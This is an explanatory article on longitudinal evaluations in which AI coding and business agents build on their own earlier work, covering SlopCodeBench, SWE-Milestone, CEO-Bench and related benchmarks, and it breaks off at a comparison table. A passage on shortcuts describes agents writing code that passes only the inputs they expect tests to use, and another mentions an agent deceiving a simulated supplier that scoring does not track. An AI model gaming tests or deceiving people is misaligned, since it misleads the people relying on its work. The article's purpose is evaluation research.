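# Evaluating AI agents that must live with the consequences of their own earlier actions

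## What changes when an agent must build on its own earlier work?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a terminal or the controls of a business program, to take many actions in a row. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and any memory is called a harness. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In most benchmarks, every task starts from a state the designers prepared, so nothing the agent did on one task affects the next.

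In longitudinal evaluations, most of which date from 2025 and 2026, later tasks start from what the same agent produced in earlier ones. The agent extends its own code, edits a document it has already edited several times, or runs a company whose bank balance and customers reflect its past decisions.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known example of a clean start, collects 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem consists of an issue (a bug report or a feature request) and the project's code as it was before a human developer dealt with the issue. The agent edits the code, and automatic tests that the agent cannot see then score the edit. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others, a median of 51 per problem, already pass and should still pass after the edit. They catch regressions, which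 are edits that break something that used to work.

SWE-bench is a single-episode benchmark, meaning that every task has a fixed starting state that the agent's earlier work cannot affect. It discards the agent's edit after scoring, and the next problem from the same project starts from the developers' code again. This design is useful because every agent faces the same 2,294 starting points, a failure on one problem can't affect another, and the problems can run in any order or all at once.

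It is easiest to see what a clean start leaves out when the same agent is tested both from a clean start and on its own earlier work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, a coding harness from Anthropic, a series of tasks in python_unidiff, a library that reads patches (text files listing changes to code). The harness ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its first task was to add a function that accepts a patch as a string of text. The project's own developers had wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the string into lines, which dropped the line-ending characters, and its code failed the hidden tests.

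The next task was to let the library's main constructor also accept strings. The agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read and reused the line-cutting logic it had written earlier, and failed on the same mismatch.

The agent, the task and the tests were the same, and only the starting code differed. SWE-bench's method would count the second task as a success, which would accurately show what the agent can do from the developers' code but would be a poor guide to how it would do if left in charge of the project.

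### The general form

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, write the arrangement as

$$y_i = \pi(x_i,\, y_{i-1})$$

Here $i$ is the step number, and each step is one task in the sequence. Some benchmarks call a step a checkpoint, milestone, event or round. At step $i$, the agent $\pi$ gets a new instruction $x_i$ and starts from the inherited state $y_{i-1}$, which is whatever its earlier work left for this step, such as files, records, notes, money or reputation. Its work produces a new state $y_i$, which the next step inherits. A run is one complete pass through the sequence.

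A single-episode benchmark has almost the same formula, $y_i = \pi(x_i, s_i)$, where $s_i$ is a starting state that the designers chose. The difference looks small until one writes out a few steps:

$$y_3 = \pi(x_3,\, \pi(x_2,\, \pi(x_1,\, y_0)))$$

The agent builds all its later work on its first piece of work. Two agents that start from the same $y_0$ will usually write different code at step one, so their later tasks are not quite the same even though the instructions are. Two runs of one agent can also diverge this way because its output varies by chance. Results at step seven are therefore harder to compare than results on problem seven of SWE-bench, where every agent starts from the same code.

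A series of related tasks makes a test longitudinal only if the agent's own work carries over from one task to the next. Orlanski and colleagues point out that replacing the agent's code with a reference solution between steps breaks the causal link between early decisions and later problems. A failure to make a change must also carry over. In the agent-history runs of Pan and colleagues, an agent that produces no valid change at one step starts the next from the same code, with the requested feature still missing.

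### What carries over, and why the conversation often doesn't

Tests differ in what they put into the inherited state. In both of the coding tests above, only the files survive from step to step. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, likewise pass on nothing but the document under edit. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, carry over a whole simulated company along with a memory file that the agent can edit. (A simulated world also moves by itself. Competitors improve and customers' tastes drift, so the state that greets the agent on Monday is only partly its own doing.)

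The remaining thing that could carry over is the conversation, the transcript of everything the agent has read, written and done so far. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) carries it over by having agents work through a long series of changes to one codebase in a single continuous session, where the harness condenses older material when the transcript gets too long. The other four designs start each step, or each simulated week, in a fresh session without the earlier transcript.

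An experiment on a much simpler task helps explain the choice. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a small dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell over time, even though the task required no planning or outside knowledge. To find out whether the cause was the length of the transcript or the mistakes in it, the researchers planted a chosen share of wrong answers in the model's own past turns. With a perfectly correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length contributed. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy at the same turn fell further. Seeing their own earlier errors made models more likely to err, and bigger models were also affected.

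A transcript, then, can itself do harm. If it carried over with the files, a failure at step ten might come from bad code or a bad transcript, and evaluators couldn't tell which from the score alone. A fresh session removes the earlier transcript as a possible cause, so step one can affect step ten only through the state that the designers chose to pass on.

It is less clear how much this matters for current agents. Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not affected by their earlier mistakes, at least on this task. The agents in recent tests mostly run on such models. There is broader evidence that longer input itself hurts performance. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which performance dropped as input grew, even when the added material was blank space. Long histories also create engineering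 problems. Chen and colleagues first tried existing open-source harnesses, but these did not manage the transcript reliably enough for 500 simulated days, so they built one that clears the history every week.

In a fresh session, though, the agent has to work out from the files alone why its earlier code is the way it is. Continuity can save effort. In the early-to-middle part of the sequences that Deng and colleagues ran, agents in a continuous session needed fewer turns than they did on the same tasks in isolation (the median ratio fell to about 0.83), apparently because they already knew their way around the code. A result from fresh sessions reflects the state an agent leaves behind, but it may underestimate a deployed agent that remembers what it was doing.

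### Length without inheritance, and with it

Long runs go wrong more often than short ones even when nothing carries over. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of steps and each step is independent of the others. The chance that 20 steps all succeed is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. That is length alone. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to ask how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to some level $s$, given a success rate $p$ per step:

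$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 95% per-step reliability can take about 14 steps with an even chance of success ($s = 0.5$), while one with 99% can take about 69. A difference of a few points on a short test can therefore become a large difference over a long run, which a simple calculation from single-episode benchmark results can show.

Now let the state carry over. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time when it starts from a clean state but only 60% of the time from a damaged one. Every failure damages the state, and nobody ever repairs it. The state at the start of step ten is clean only if all nine earlier steps succeeded, which has a probability of $0.95^9$, about 63%. The chance of success at step ten is therefore

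$$0.63 \times 0.95 + 0.37 \times 0.60 \approx 0.82$$

A single-episode test of the same agent on the same task would still show 95%, because it never starts the agent from a damaged state. Calculating the 82% also requires the 60%, which evaluators can measure only by starting the agent from damage it caused itself.

The chance that all 20 steps succeed is 36% in both versions of this example, because damage begins only after the first failure, when the run is already imperfect. At least in this simple model, a score that counts only flawless runs therefore cannot distinguish the effect of length from the effect of inheritance. Inheritance raises the expected number of failures over 20 steps from 1 to about 3.5.

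Repair also matters a lot. If the agent repaired the damage in half of the steps that began with it, success at step ten would be about 92% instead of 82%.

These numbers are made up. With real agents, damage comes in degrees, and inheritance can also help, as when an earlier change happens to lay the groundwork for a later one. A falling success rate can also have other causes. Later tasks may be harder, and in a continuous session the transcript is also longer. Running the task at step ten again from a clean state, as described at the beginning of this section, helps separate these causes. In the example, the agent would score 95% from the clean state and 82% from the state its earlier work had left, so inheritance explains the 13-point gap. Pan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both make such a comparison, though in the continuous sessions of *SWE-Milestone* the gap also includes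 any effect of the transcript. Many longitudinal tests have no clean-state runs, so their downward curves call for more caution.

A short longitudinal run is also not a safe substitute for a long one. Laban and colleagues found that two models that performed almost equally well after two edits could perform very differently after twenty.

### What the extra trouble is supposed to buy

Researchers hope these tests will catch problems that single-episode benchmarks miss, and they name technical debt most often. Cunningham (1992) introduced the idea in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report on building investment portfolio software. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds up development as long as the programmers soon pay it back with a rewrite. If they don't, all the time they spend working on not-quite-right code is interest, and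 enough of it can bring an organisation to a standstill. The report does not use the phrase "technical debt", which became the usual name later, and the concept has since broadened. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, credits Cunningham with the concept but adds that such debt is not limited to first-time code. The term now means the future cost of a change that meets an immediate need.

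Cunningham had in mind code that works and satisfies the customer. Pan and colleagues call this code debt. The code does its job but is harder to build on, perhaps because it spreads over too many files or adds needless dependencies. They distinguish code debt from inherited test failures, where tests from an earlier step already fail in the code that a later step starts from. The line-cutting function in python_unidiff left an inherited test failure. Better-organised code would reduce code debt, but to fix an inherited test failure, someone has to notice the broken behaviour and correct it.

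Making an agent build on its own earlier work is also intended to expose shortcuts, which are actions that pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. For example, an agent might write code that returns the right answer only for the inputs it expects the tests to use. Deng and colleagues argue that isolated tasks let agents take shortcuts that pass the immediate tests while technical debt builds up unnoticed. The hope is that the missing work will show when the agent has to extend that code two steps later.

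An agent can also cause deferred harm, which is damage that appears only after the step that caused it has been scored. This harm need not involve code. In Chen and colleagues' simulated company, a bad decision may look fine in the week it is made but later drive customers away and hurt the company's reputation.

The consequences of an agent's earlier work must affect it later in the same run and count toward its score, which a longer test does not guarantee. If the second python_unidiff task had concerned an unrelated part of the library, the faulty function would have caused no trouble. A test that scores only the newest feature will miss even an outright break in an old one, which is why Orlanski and colleagues rerun the tests from all earlier steps at each new step.

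Every run also has a horizon, a number of steps or simulated days after which nothing is scored. *CEO-Bench* scores the agent on its cash at the end of day 500, so ruining the company's reputation on day 499 barely lowers its score. Harm to someone the simulation does not track, such as a supplier whom the agent deceives and never deals with again, does not lower the score however long the run is, unless the designers include that harm in the scoring.

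## Does an agent's code get worse as the agent keeps extending it?

SlopCodeBench tests whether programs work and also checks them for signs of code debt ("slop" is slang for bulky, careless AI output). The agent writes a program from scratch to meet a short specification, and each later step extends that specification. The latest version has 36 problems of three to eight steps each, for a total of 196 steps. In March 2026 it had 20 problems and 93 steps. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and dropped any that leading agents could solve in one attempt or that did not really test design decisions.

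### How the first step binds the fifth

In the problem code_search, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code. The specifications arrive in this order:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match code by its structure. In the pattern `print($X)`, for example, `$X` stands for any piece of code, and the tool must report what it stood for in each match.
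4. Add selector rules, which pick out code by its grammatical type, and fix matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

At step one the agent sees only the first item. A quick solution is a loop that opens every file ending in .py and writes out a result wherever it finds a match. A more careful one uses a table of file endings and languages, and a single function that writes results. Both can pass the tests. At step two the table needs nine new entries, while the loop needs new conditions wherever it works only for Python. Step three adds a parser for each language (which turns code into a tree of its grammatical parts) and a new field in the results. By step five, the agent with the table can add three languages in one place, while the agent with the loop has to find every spot that depends on a particular language, and any spot it misses is a bug.

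Real agents at step three often behaved more like the first of these. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post by the benchmark's makers about the 93-step version, compares several solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a function of more than 140 lines that assembled the result record in four separate places, so a change to the output format would need four edits. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sent the new kind of search through a separate code path, which also left four places to update. Opus 4.5 did better by adding one branch to its existing function and keeping the parsing in a separate class, though that class returned incomplete results, which the calling code had to copy field by field.

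### Why the design is free and the tests are hidden

The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as the command, its inputs and its output, and don't name any internal functions. If a specification required a function that takes the language as an argument, it would reveal the better design to the agent, and the benchmark could no longer measure whether the agent finds it. Visible tests could give similar hints. The hidden tests run the finished program from the outside, so any internal design can pass.

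The drawback is that agents have to work out some details for themselves. At step three of code_search, the specification gives an example of how to order certain matches but not the rule. The researchers used trial runs to find and fix ambiguous tests, and their scoring ignores trivial differences such as the order of fields. Still, an agent may fail a test because it misread the specification rather than because of the state of its code.

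The benchmark therefore reports three solve rates. The strict rate is the share of steps at which the program passes all the new tests and all the tests from earlier steps. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests. The core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows outright. Of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues evaluated, GPT 5.5 had the best strict rate, 14.8% (29 of the 196 steps), and the best isolated rate, 28.1%. Opus 4.6 had the best core rate, 67.3%. No model solved any problem from first step to last.

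Broken old features explain only part of the low strict rate, since even GPT 5.5 failed at least one new test on 72% of steps. Agents usually got the main behaviour right but missed edge cases.

Scores also fell over the course of a problem, with the core rate dropping from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last. The core rate was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the start and 5.4 times at the end, so the isolated rate must have fallen from about 26% to under 7%. The average cost of a step grew by a factor of 2.2. SlopCodeBench has no clean-state runs, so these results don't show how much of the change came from the agent's own earlier code. The researchers also measured the code itself to look for decay more directly.

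### Two measures of decay

The first measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple decision such as an `if`. Each function $f$ has a mass that combines its complexity with its length in source lines of code (SLOC):

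$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

If a program has three functions with complexities of 20, 5 and 4 and lengths of 100, 25 and 16 lines, their masses are $20 \times 10 = 200$, $5 \times 5 = 25$ and $4 \times 4 = 16$. Only the first function is above the cutoff, so erosion is $200/241$, or about 0.83.

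Now suppose the agent splits the long function into four functions of 25 lines each and divides its 19 decisions among them. Their complexities are 6, 6, 6 and 5, all below the cutoff, so erosion drops to zero even though the program still makes the same decisions. The split improves the code if each function makes sense by itself, and makes it harder to follow if a reader has to jump between them, but the score is zero either way.

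The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\,\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}\,|}{\text{lines of code}}$$

A set of 137 automatic rules flags wasteful lines, such as lines that rebuild a list where a simple filter would work. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, a program went from 3.6 highly complex functions to 23.7, and the complexity of its worst function rose from 27.5 to 69. The number of complex functions would grow somewhat in any expanding program, but the rise in the worst function's complexity is harder to justify. In a problem called forge, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent first used a standard library to read command-line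 options, but later replaced it with a hand-written loop that had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

The rise in verbosity came mostly from duplication, which grew 96%, while the density of flagged patterns hardly changed. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* traces one duplicated function through a circuit simulator that Opus 4.5 wrote. At step three, the agent wrote a function to read numbers. Step four required some numbers to contain an unknown digit, X, so the agent copied the whole function and altered the copy. By step eight, it had added more than 4,500 lines without merging the two functions.

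### Is the comparison with human code fair?

Code written by people also gets messier with age. To find out how much, Orlanski and colleagues computed both measures for 473 open-source Python repositories (projects stored with their full edit history). They sampled up to 30 commits, or saved edits, from each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
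| Rise in erosion per step or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share of histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Agents' code had about twice the erosion and verbosity of human code, and both rose at least five times as fast, though there are reasons to discount these ratios.

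The agents' programs were small and new, while many of the repositories were large and mature. Size affects erosion: if the three-function program above gained 100 small functions with a mass of 20 each, its erosion would fall from 0.83 to 0.09, even though the long function would still be there. But real projects also gain long functions as they grow, and average erosion was similar in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars (0.33) and those with at least 10,000 (0.37). This counts somewhat against size as the explanation, although stars measure popularity, not size, and even a hobby project may be far older than a program an agent wrote in an hour or two.

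The verbosity rules also target habits that the researchers had noticed in agents' code, so they may miss wasteful habits more common among people. And projects sometimes use duplication to organise their code. The widely used transformers library scores 0.451, above the agent average, largely because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

The growth rates are hard to compare because one is per agent step and the other is per sampled commit. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, whereas the gap between two sampled commits could contain a one-line fix or a year of work. The average repository contributed about 29 commits, and the average SlopCodeBench problem has between five and six steps. At the rates in the table, verbosity rises by roughly 0.06 over both a human project's sampled history and an agent's run. The agents' rise took far fewer steps,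 but each step was a much larger part of the program's development.

The last two rows of the table avoid this problem because they record only whether each history ended worse than it began. They suggest that rising erosion distinguishes agents from humans more than rising verbosity does, since verbosity rose nearly as often in human projects. A cleaner test would have human programmers build the same 36 programs, one specification at a time.

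### Can better instructions stop the decline?

The prompt in the main experiment told agents that they only needed to satisfy the specification completely, so they had little reason to write tidy code. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three GPT models. An "anti-slop" prompt warned against problems such as giant functions, heavy nesting and long if/else chains. A "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy the code.

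Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity from the start. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The average human repository has more erosion and about the same verbosity, so much of the twofold gap between agents and humans seems to depend on the prompt's instructions.

The prompts did little to slow the decline. The code still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per step, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. Strict solve rates also fell, by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5 went from 29 strictly solved steps to 18, while GPT 5.3 Codex lost none. Some of that could be chance, since there was only one run per model and prompt.

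More persistent feedback does seem to stop the rise in erosion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave agents a short report after every turn in which they changed code. The report listed each function the agent had just changed whose complexity was above 6, with a request to bring it under the limit. The experiment ran four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. In the control runs, agents received the same general advice about tidy code just as often, but no measurements.

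The advice alone lowered final erosion by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 ended at 0.05, but the other three models still ended between 0.43 and 0.70. With the complexity reports, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every step, so erosion doesn't have to rise as agents extend their own code.

Chapados and colleagues checked how much of this was real tidying by putting every eligible function that the program used only once back into the function that called it. For three of the four models, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained, which suggests that the agents had mostly split long functions into pieces, as in the worked example. But the total amount of branching in those models' programs also fell by 14–21%, so the agents had done more than split functions. The researchers read 20 of the largest reductions and judged that 17 had divided the code into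 sensible, testable parts.

### Have newer models improved?

Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, includes models released since May 2026. This selection from November includes GPT 5.5 for comparison. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
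| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best strict rate has risen from 29 steps to 32. Core rates have improved more, which fits the earlier pattern of agents handling the main behaviour but missing details. Erosion shows no clear downward trend. GPT 6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both had lower erosion at extra high effort, but only Astra also had a higher strict rate.

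Verbosity looks better, and GPT 6 Astra at extra high effort scores below the human average of 0.19. That score needs some caution because the same leaderboard lists 83% of Astra's lines as flagged. Under the published definition, verbosity includes all flagged lines, so it can't be lower than 0.83. The two columns evidently use different counts. The leaderboard has no results yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

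### Does the decay make later work harder?

Erosion and verbosity describe the text of a program. They don't measure whether the next change took longer or failed more often, so treating a rise in them as a decline in code quality assumes that the code became harder to change.

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one step predicted the next step's pass rate and cost. Erosion had almost no correlation with pass rate (−0.018) and a weak one with cost (0.167). Program length correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502), but long programs also tend to occur late in a problem, when the specifications may be harder.

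Correlations like these could miss a real effect, but the feedback experiment is stronger evidence because it changed erosion directly. Complexity reports removed nearly all the erosion that remained under general advice, yet the final programs passed only 0.3 percentage points more of the hidden tests on average, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +1.8. Pan and colleagues likewise found that no structural property they measured predicted when an agent's earlier code would make its next task fail. Results can also depend on which measure is used. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compared two software architectures using SlopCodeBench's erosion score and eleven other structural measures, and the erosion score gave the opposite result from the others.

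Chapados and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's programs are too small, and its sequences too short, for good structure to help. They also note that tidier code would not fix many of the failures, which come from misread specifications or missed edge cases in code that is already simple.

An experiment on larger codebases partly tests the first idea. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared six pairs of repositories, three with tens of thousands of lines and three with more than 100,000. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one was much messier. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it used 7–8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

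Both researchers work at SonarSource, whose code analyser supplied the definition of "clean", so they had a commercial reason to hope for a larger effect. Messy code made the agent's work somewhat more expensive but did not make it fail, which fits the weak link between erosion and cost in SlopCodeBench. But each task was a single change, so the experiment does not show whether those small extra costs would build up over a long series of changes.

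## Can agents keep a real codebase working through a series of changes?

SlopCodeBench's programs are small, and the agent writes every line of them. Professional programmers more often change large codebases that other people designed, where an edit can break any of thousands of existing features. SWE-Milestone, originally called *EvoClaw*, tests agents in that setting by replaying part of the history of seven open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the search tool ripgrep. The agent has to make a series of changes that the projects' developers once made, each to its own version of the code.

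### From commits to milestones

Single commits from a project's history make poor tasks. Many only fix a typo, a few are very large, and neighbouring commits may be unrelated. Whole releases are too coarse because each combines hundreds of commits. Deng and colleagues therefore group commits into milestones, each a coherent piece of work. One milestone, for example, updates the Go framework go-zero to use a new version of its database access library. The average milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files.

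A pipeline called DeepCommit, in which AI agents do much of the work, builds the milestones as follows:

1. It takes the main-branch commits between two releases and drops those that touch only documentation, configuration or other non-source files.
2. It finds out which commits rewrite lines that earlier commits wrote.
3. An AI agent picks "seed" commits that each begin a distinct piece of work and gathers related commits around them. It then splits groups that are too large and merges those that are too small.
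4. It draws an arrow between two milestones wherever one needs the other. The result is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the arrows never lead back to where they started.
5. It rebuilds the code by applying the commits in the order of the graph, checks that each version compiles, and runs the tests three times to remove any that pass or fail at random.

An AI agent then writes a specification for each milestone based on the developers' code, and human experts revise it. The benchmark has 98 scored milestones in five programming languages, with 109 dependencies between milestones.

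This selection favours interconnected commits. For scikit-learn, DeepCommit kept 201 of the 373 commits that a human annotator had sorted into milestones, and it tended to drop those with few links to others. An early mistake probably has more chances to do harm in the resulting sequence than in the project's everyday work.

### How the agent works, and how its work is scored

The agent reads a queue of milestones whose prerequisites are complete. It picks one, reads the specification, edits the code, runs any existing tests it chooses, and marks its version as submitted. The evaluation software copies that version into a separate container and runs the hidden tests there while the agent moves on. A milestone counts as complete once it is submitted, so faulty work still unlocks the milestones that depend on it. The agent can't resubmit a milestone, but it can repair the fault during later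 work.

Two numbers describe each milestone $m$. Recall is the share of the required new behaviour that works:

$$\text{Recall}_m = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{N_{\text{required}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{required}}$ counts the tests that should go from failing to passing, and $N_{\text{fixed}}$ counts those that do. Precision compares these repairs with the old tests that the agent broke:

$$\text{Precision}_m = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}} + 1}{N_{\text{fixed}} + N_{\text{broken}} + 1}$$

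The added 1 avoids a division by zero when an agent neither fixes nor breaks anything. The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low. Deng and colleagues average the scores within each project and then across the seven projects.

An agent can have low precision even when it breaks only a small share of the old tests. The average milestone has about 17 tests that should start passing and 6,218 that should keep passing. If an agent fixes 15 of the 17 and breaks 30 old tests, its recall is 88%, its precision is 16/46, or 35%, and its score is about 50%, even though 99.5% of the old tests still pass.

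The lists of tests come from the developers' versions of the code, not the agent's. If the agent never repairs those 30 tests, they would seem to count against it again at the next milestone, even if it breaks nothing new.

### Does the fall from 80% to 38% compare like with like?

Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code. When they worked through the sequence on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. The best resolve rate, the share of milestones where every required test passes, was 13.37%.

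The 13.37% resolve rate belongs to another agent, Gemini 3 Pro, whose overall score was only 24.25%. Opus 4.6 in OpenHands resolved 8.46% of milestones. The 13.37% is also not comparable with the isolated score of 80%, because that score gives partial credit and the resolve rate gives none.

Both conditions use the same milestones, but the models are less closely matched. Deng and colleagues ran 12 models through the sequences and plotted isolated results for several, but they don't list an isolated score for each model. The clearest matched comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on scikit-learn, where it scored 93.2% in isolation and 21.1% in sequence.

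The 80% also partly reflects how the researchers wrote the specifications. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation, looked at the tests it failed, and added whatever the specification had left out. They repeated this until leading models typically reached 80–90%. This is a reasonable way to make sure the tasks are solvable, and the annotators also replayed whole sequences to find gaps. But it makes the isolated score more a result of calibration than a finding about agents.

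The remaining effect is still large. Agents could do most of this work from a clean state but not from the state they had left behind. The direction of the effect is more certain than its 42-point size, which depends on the calibration, on any repeated counting of old damage, and on the transcript that carries over in these continuous sessions.

### Why progress stalls

To see where the points went, Deng and colleagues added up each agent's scores over the sequence and fitted a curve to the running total:

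$$y = a\,(1 - e^{-bx})$$

Here $x$ is progress through the sequence and $a$ is the ceiling. The slope is $ab\,e^{-bx}$, so with a larger $b$, the gain from each new milestone shrinks faster. The running total of recall rose in nearly a straight line, which means that agents implemented new features about as well late in the sequence as early on. The running total of precision flattened out because broken old features piled up faster than agents repaired them.

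In *EvoClaw*, a summary for a wider audience, Deng and Chen project that Opus 4.6 would level off at roughly 45%. A curve of this form always levels off, so the projection partly assumes that a ceiling exists. However, the researchers got similar ceilings when they fitted shorter stretches of the data, and the isolated totals stayed close to straight lines.

They also followed individual errors by tracking each test that went from passing to failing through all later milestones, until the agent repaired it or the run ended. In the runs of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the events in these chains of errors. An AI reviewer attributed about 57% of events to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing incorrectly, and the rest to missing pieces and unnecessary changes.

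Such an error can be small, as in one case from Apache Dubbo, a Java framework. Dubbo passes each parameter along a chain of components, which decide whether to accept it and then process it. The milestone required the last component to skip part of the processing for parameters that carry a stream of data. The agent put the check for these parameters in the accepting function instead of the processing function, so the component rejected them and three old tests failed.

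Some errors stop whole groups of tests from running. In around 17% of the events, a logic error had kept a test from running. There can therefore be far more failing tests than separate mistakes, and a single repair might restore many tests.

### Other ways to build a sequence

Real users also change their minds. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total, and every task includes at least one correction and one instruction that contradicts an earlier one. The blog post *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes a task in which the agent writes a tool for building software. In round one, the tool must continue with independent jobs when one job fails. In round five, it must start no further jobs after a failure, unless the user sets an option that restores the old behaviour. The hidden tests change to match, so the agent has to reverse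 one rule and keep all the others.

When a round contradicted an earlier one, 14.9% of failures came from obsolete behaviour that the agent had left in place. In rounds that only added features, 90.1% of failures came from missed requirements and 2.4% from breaking old behaviour. Missed requirements were the main cause of failure for both strong and weak agents, although the blog post calls regressions "the real bottleneck". In SWE-Milestone, by contrast, regressions held agents back the most. One likely reason for the difference is that EvoCode-Bench ends a run at the first failure, which gives regressions no time to accumulate.

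*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a target version of the codebase instead of a fixed list of instructions. Each of its 100 tasks starts from one version of a Python project, and the target is a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits away. An "architect" agent reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, which a "programmer" agent implements. Both agents may read the tests but not run them. The cycle repeats up to 20 times, so work that fails in one round can return as a requirement in the next.

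Progress $a_i$ after round $i$ is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed, and it turns negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. The final score gives later rounds more weight when $\gamma$ is above 1:

$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

The researchers present this as a measure of maintainability, reasoning that messy code will make an agent's later changes harder. That may be true, but an agent that simply keeps getting more work done also earns a high late score. Their count of regressions is easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a passing test, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half.

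Three further benchmarks build chains from existing project histories or tasks:

- *SWE-Chain* (2026) has agents upgrade Python packages from release to release, in 12 chains with 155 upgrades. Nine combinations of model and harness resolved 44.8% on average, with a combined precision and recall score of 50.2%.
- *ChainSWE* (2026) strings together 304 bug fixes from SWE-bench and its relatives into 100 chains, about three bugs each. Its main finding is qualitative, a division of agents' failures into "overshoot" and "undershoot".
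- SWE-STEPS, by Shastry and colleagues (2026), uses sequences of pull requests (proposed changes that developers submit for review) in Python projects. It too found that agents did worse as their own work accumulated.

Two other benchmarks use similar material but don't make agents build on their own code. *SWE-EVO* (2025) gives the agent all the changes between two releases as one task. Its specifications are longer and its edits larger than those in SWE-bench, but the agent never receives a new request after its work has gone wrong. *EvoArena* (2026) presents milestones one by one but replaces the agent's code with the developers' after each. Only 29.8% of its later milestones change a file that an earlier one touched, so many early mistakes might never affect later work even if the agent's own code were kept.

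The table compares the designs with the fullest published detail, along with Multi-step SWE, a test of newer models that comes up below.

| | SWE-Milestone | EvoCode-Bench | SWE-CI | Multi-step SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
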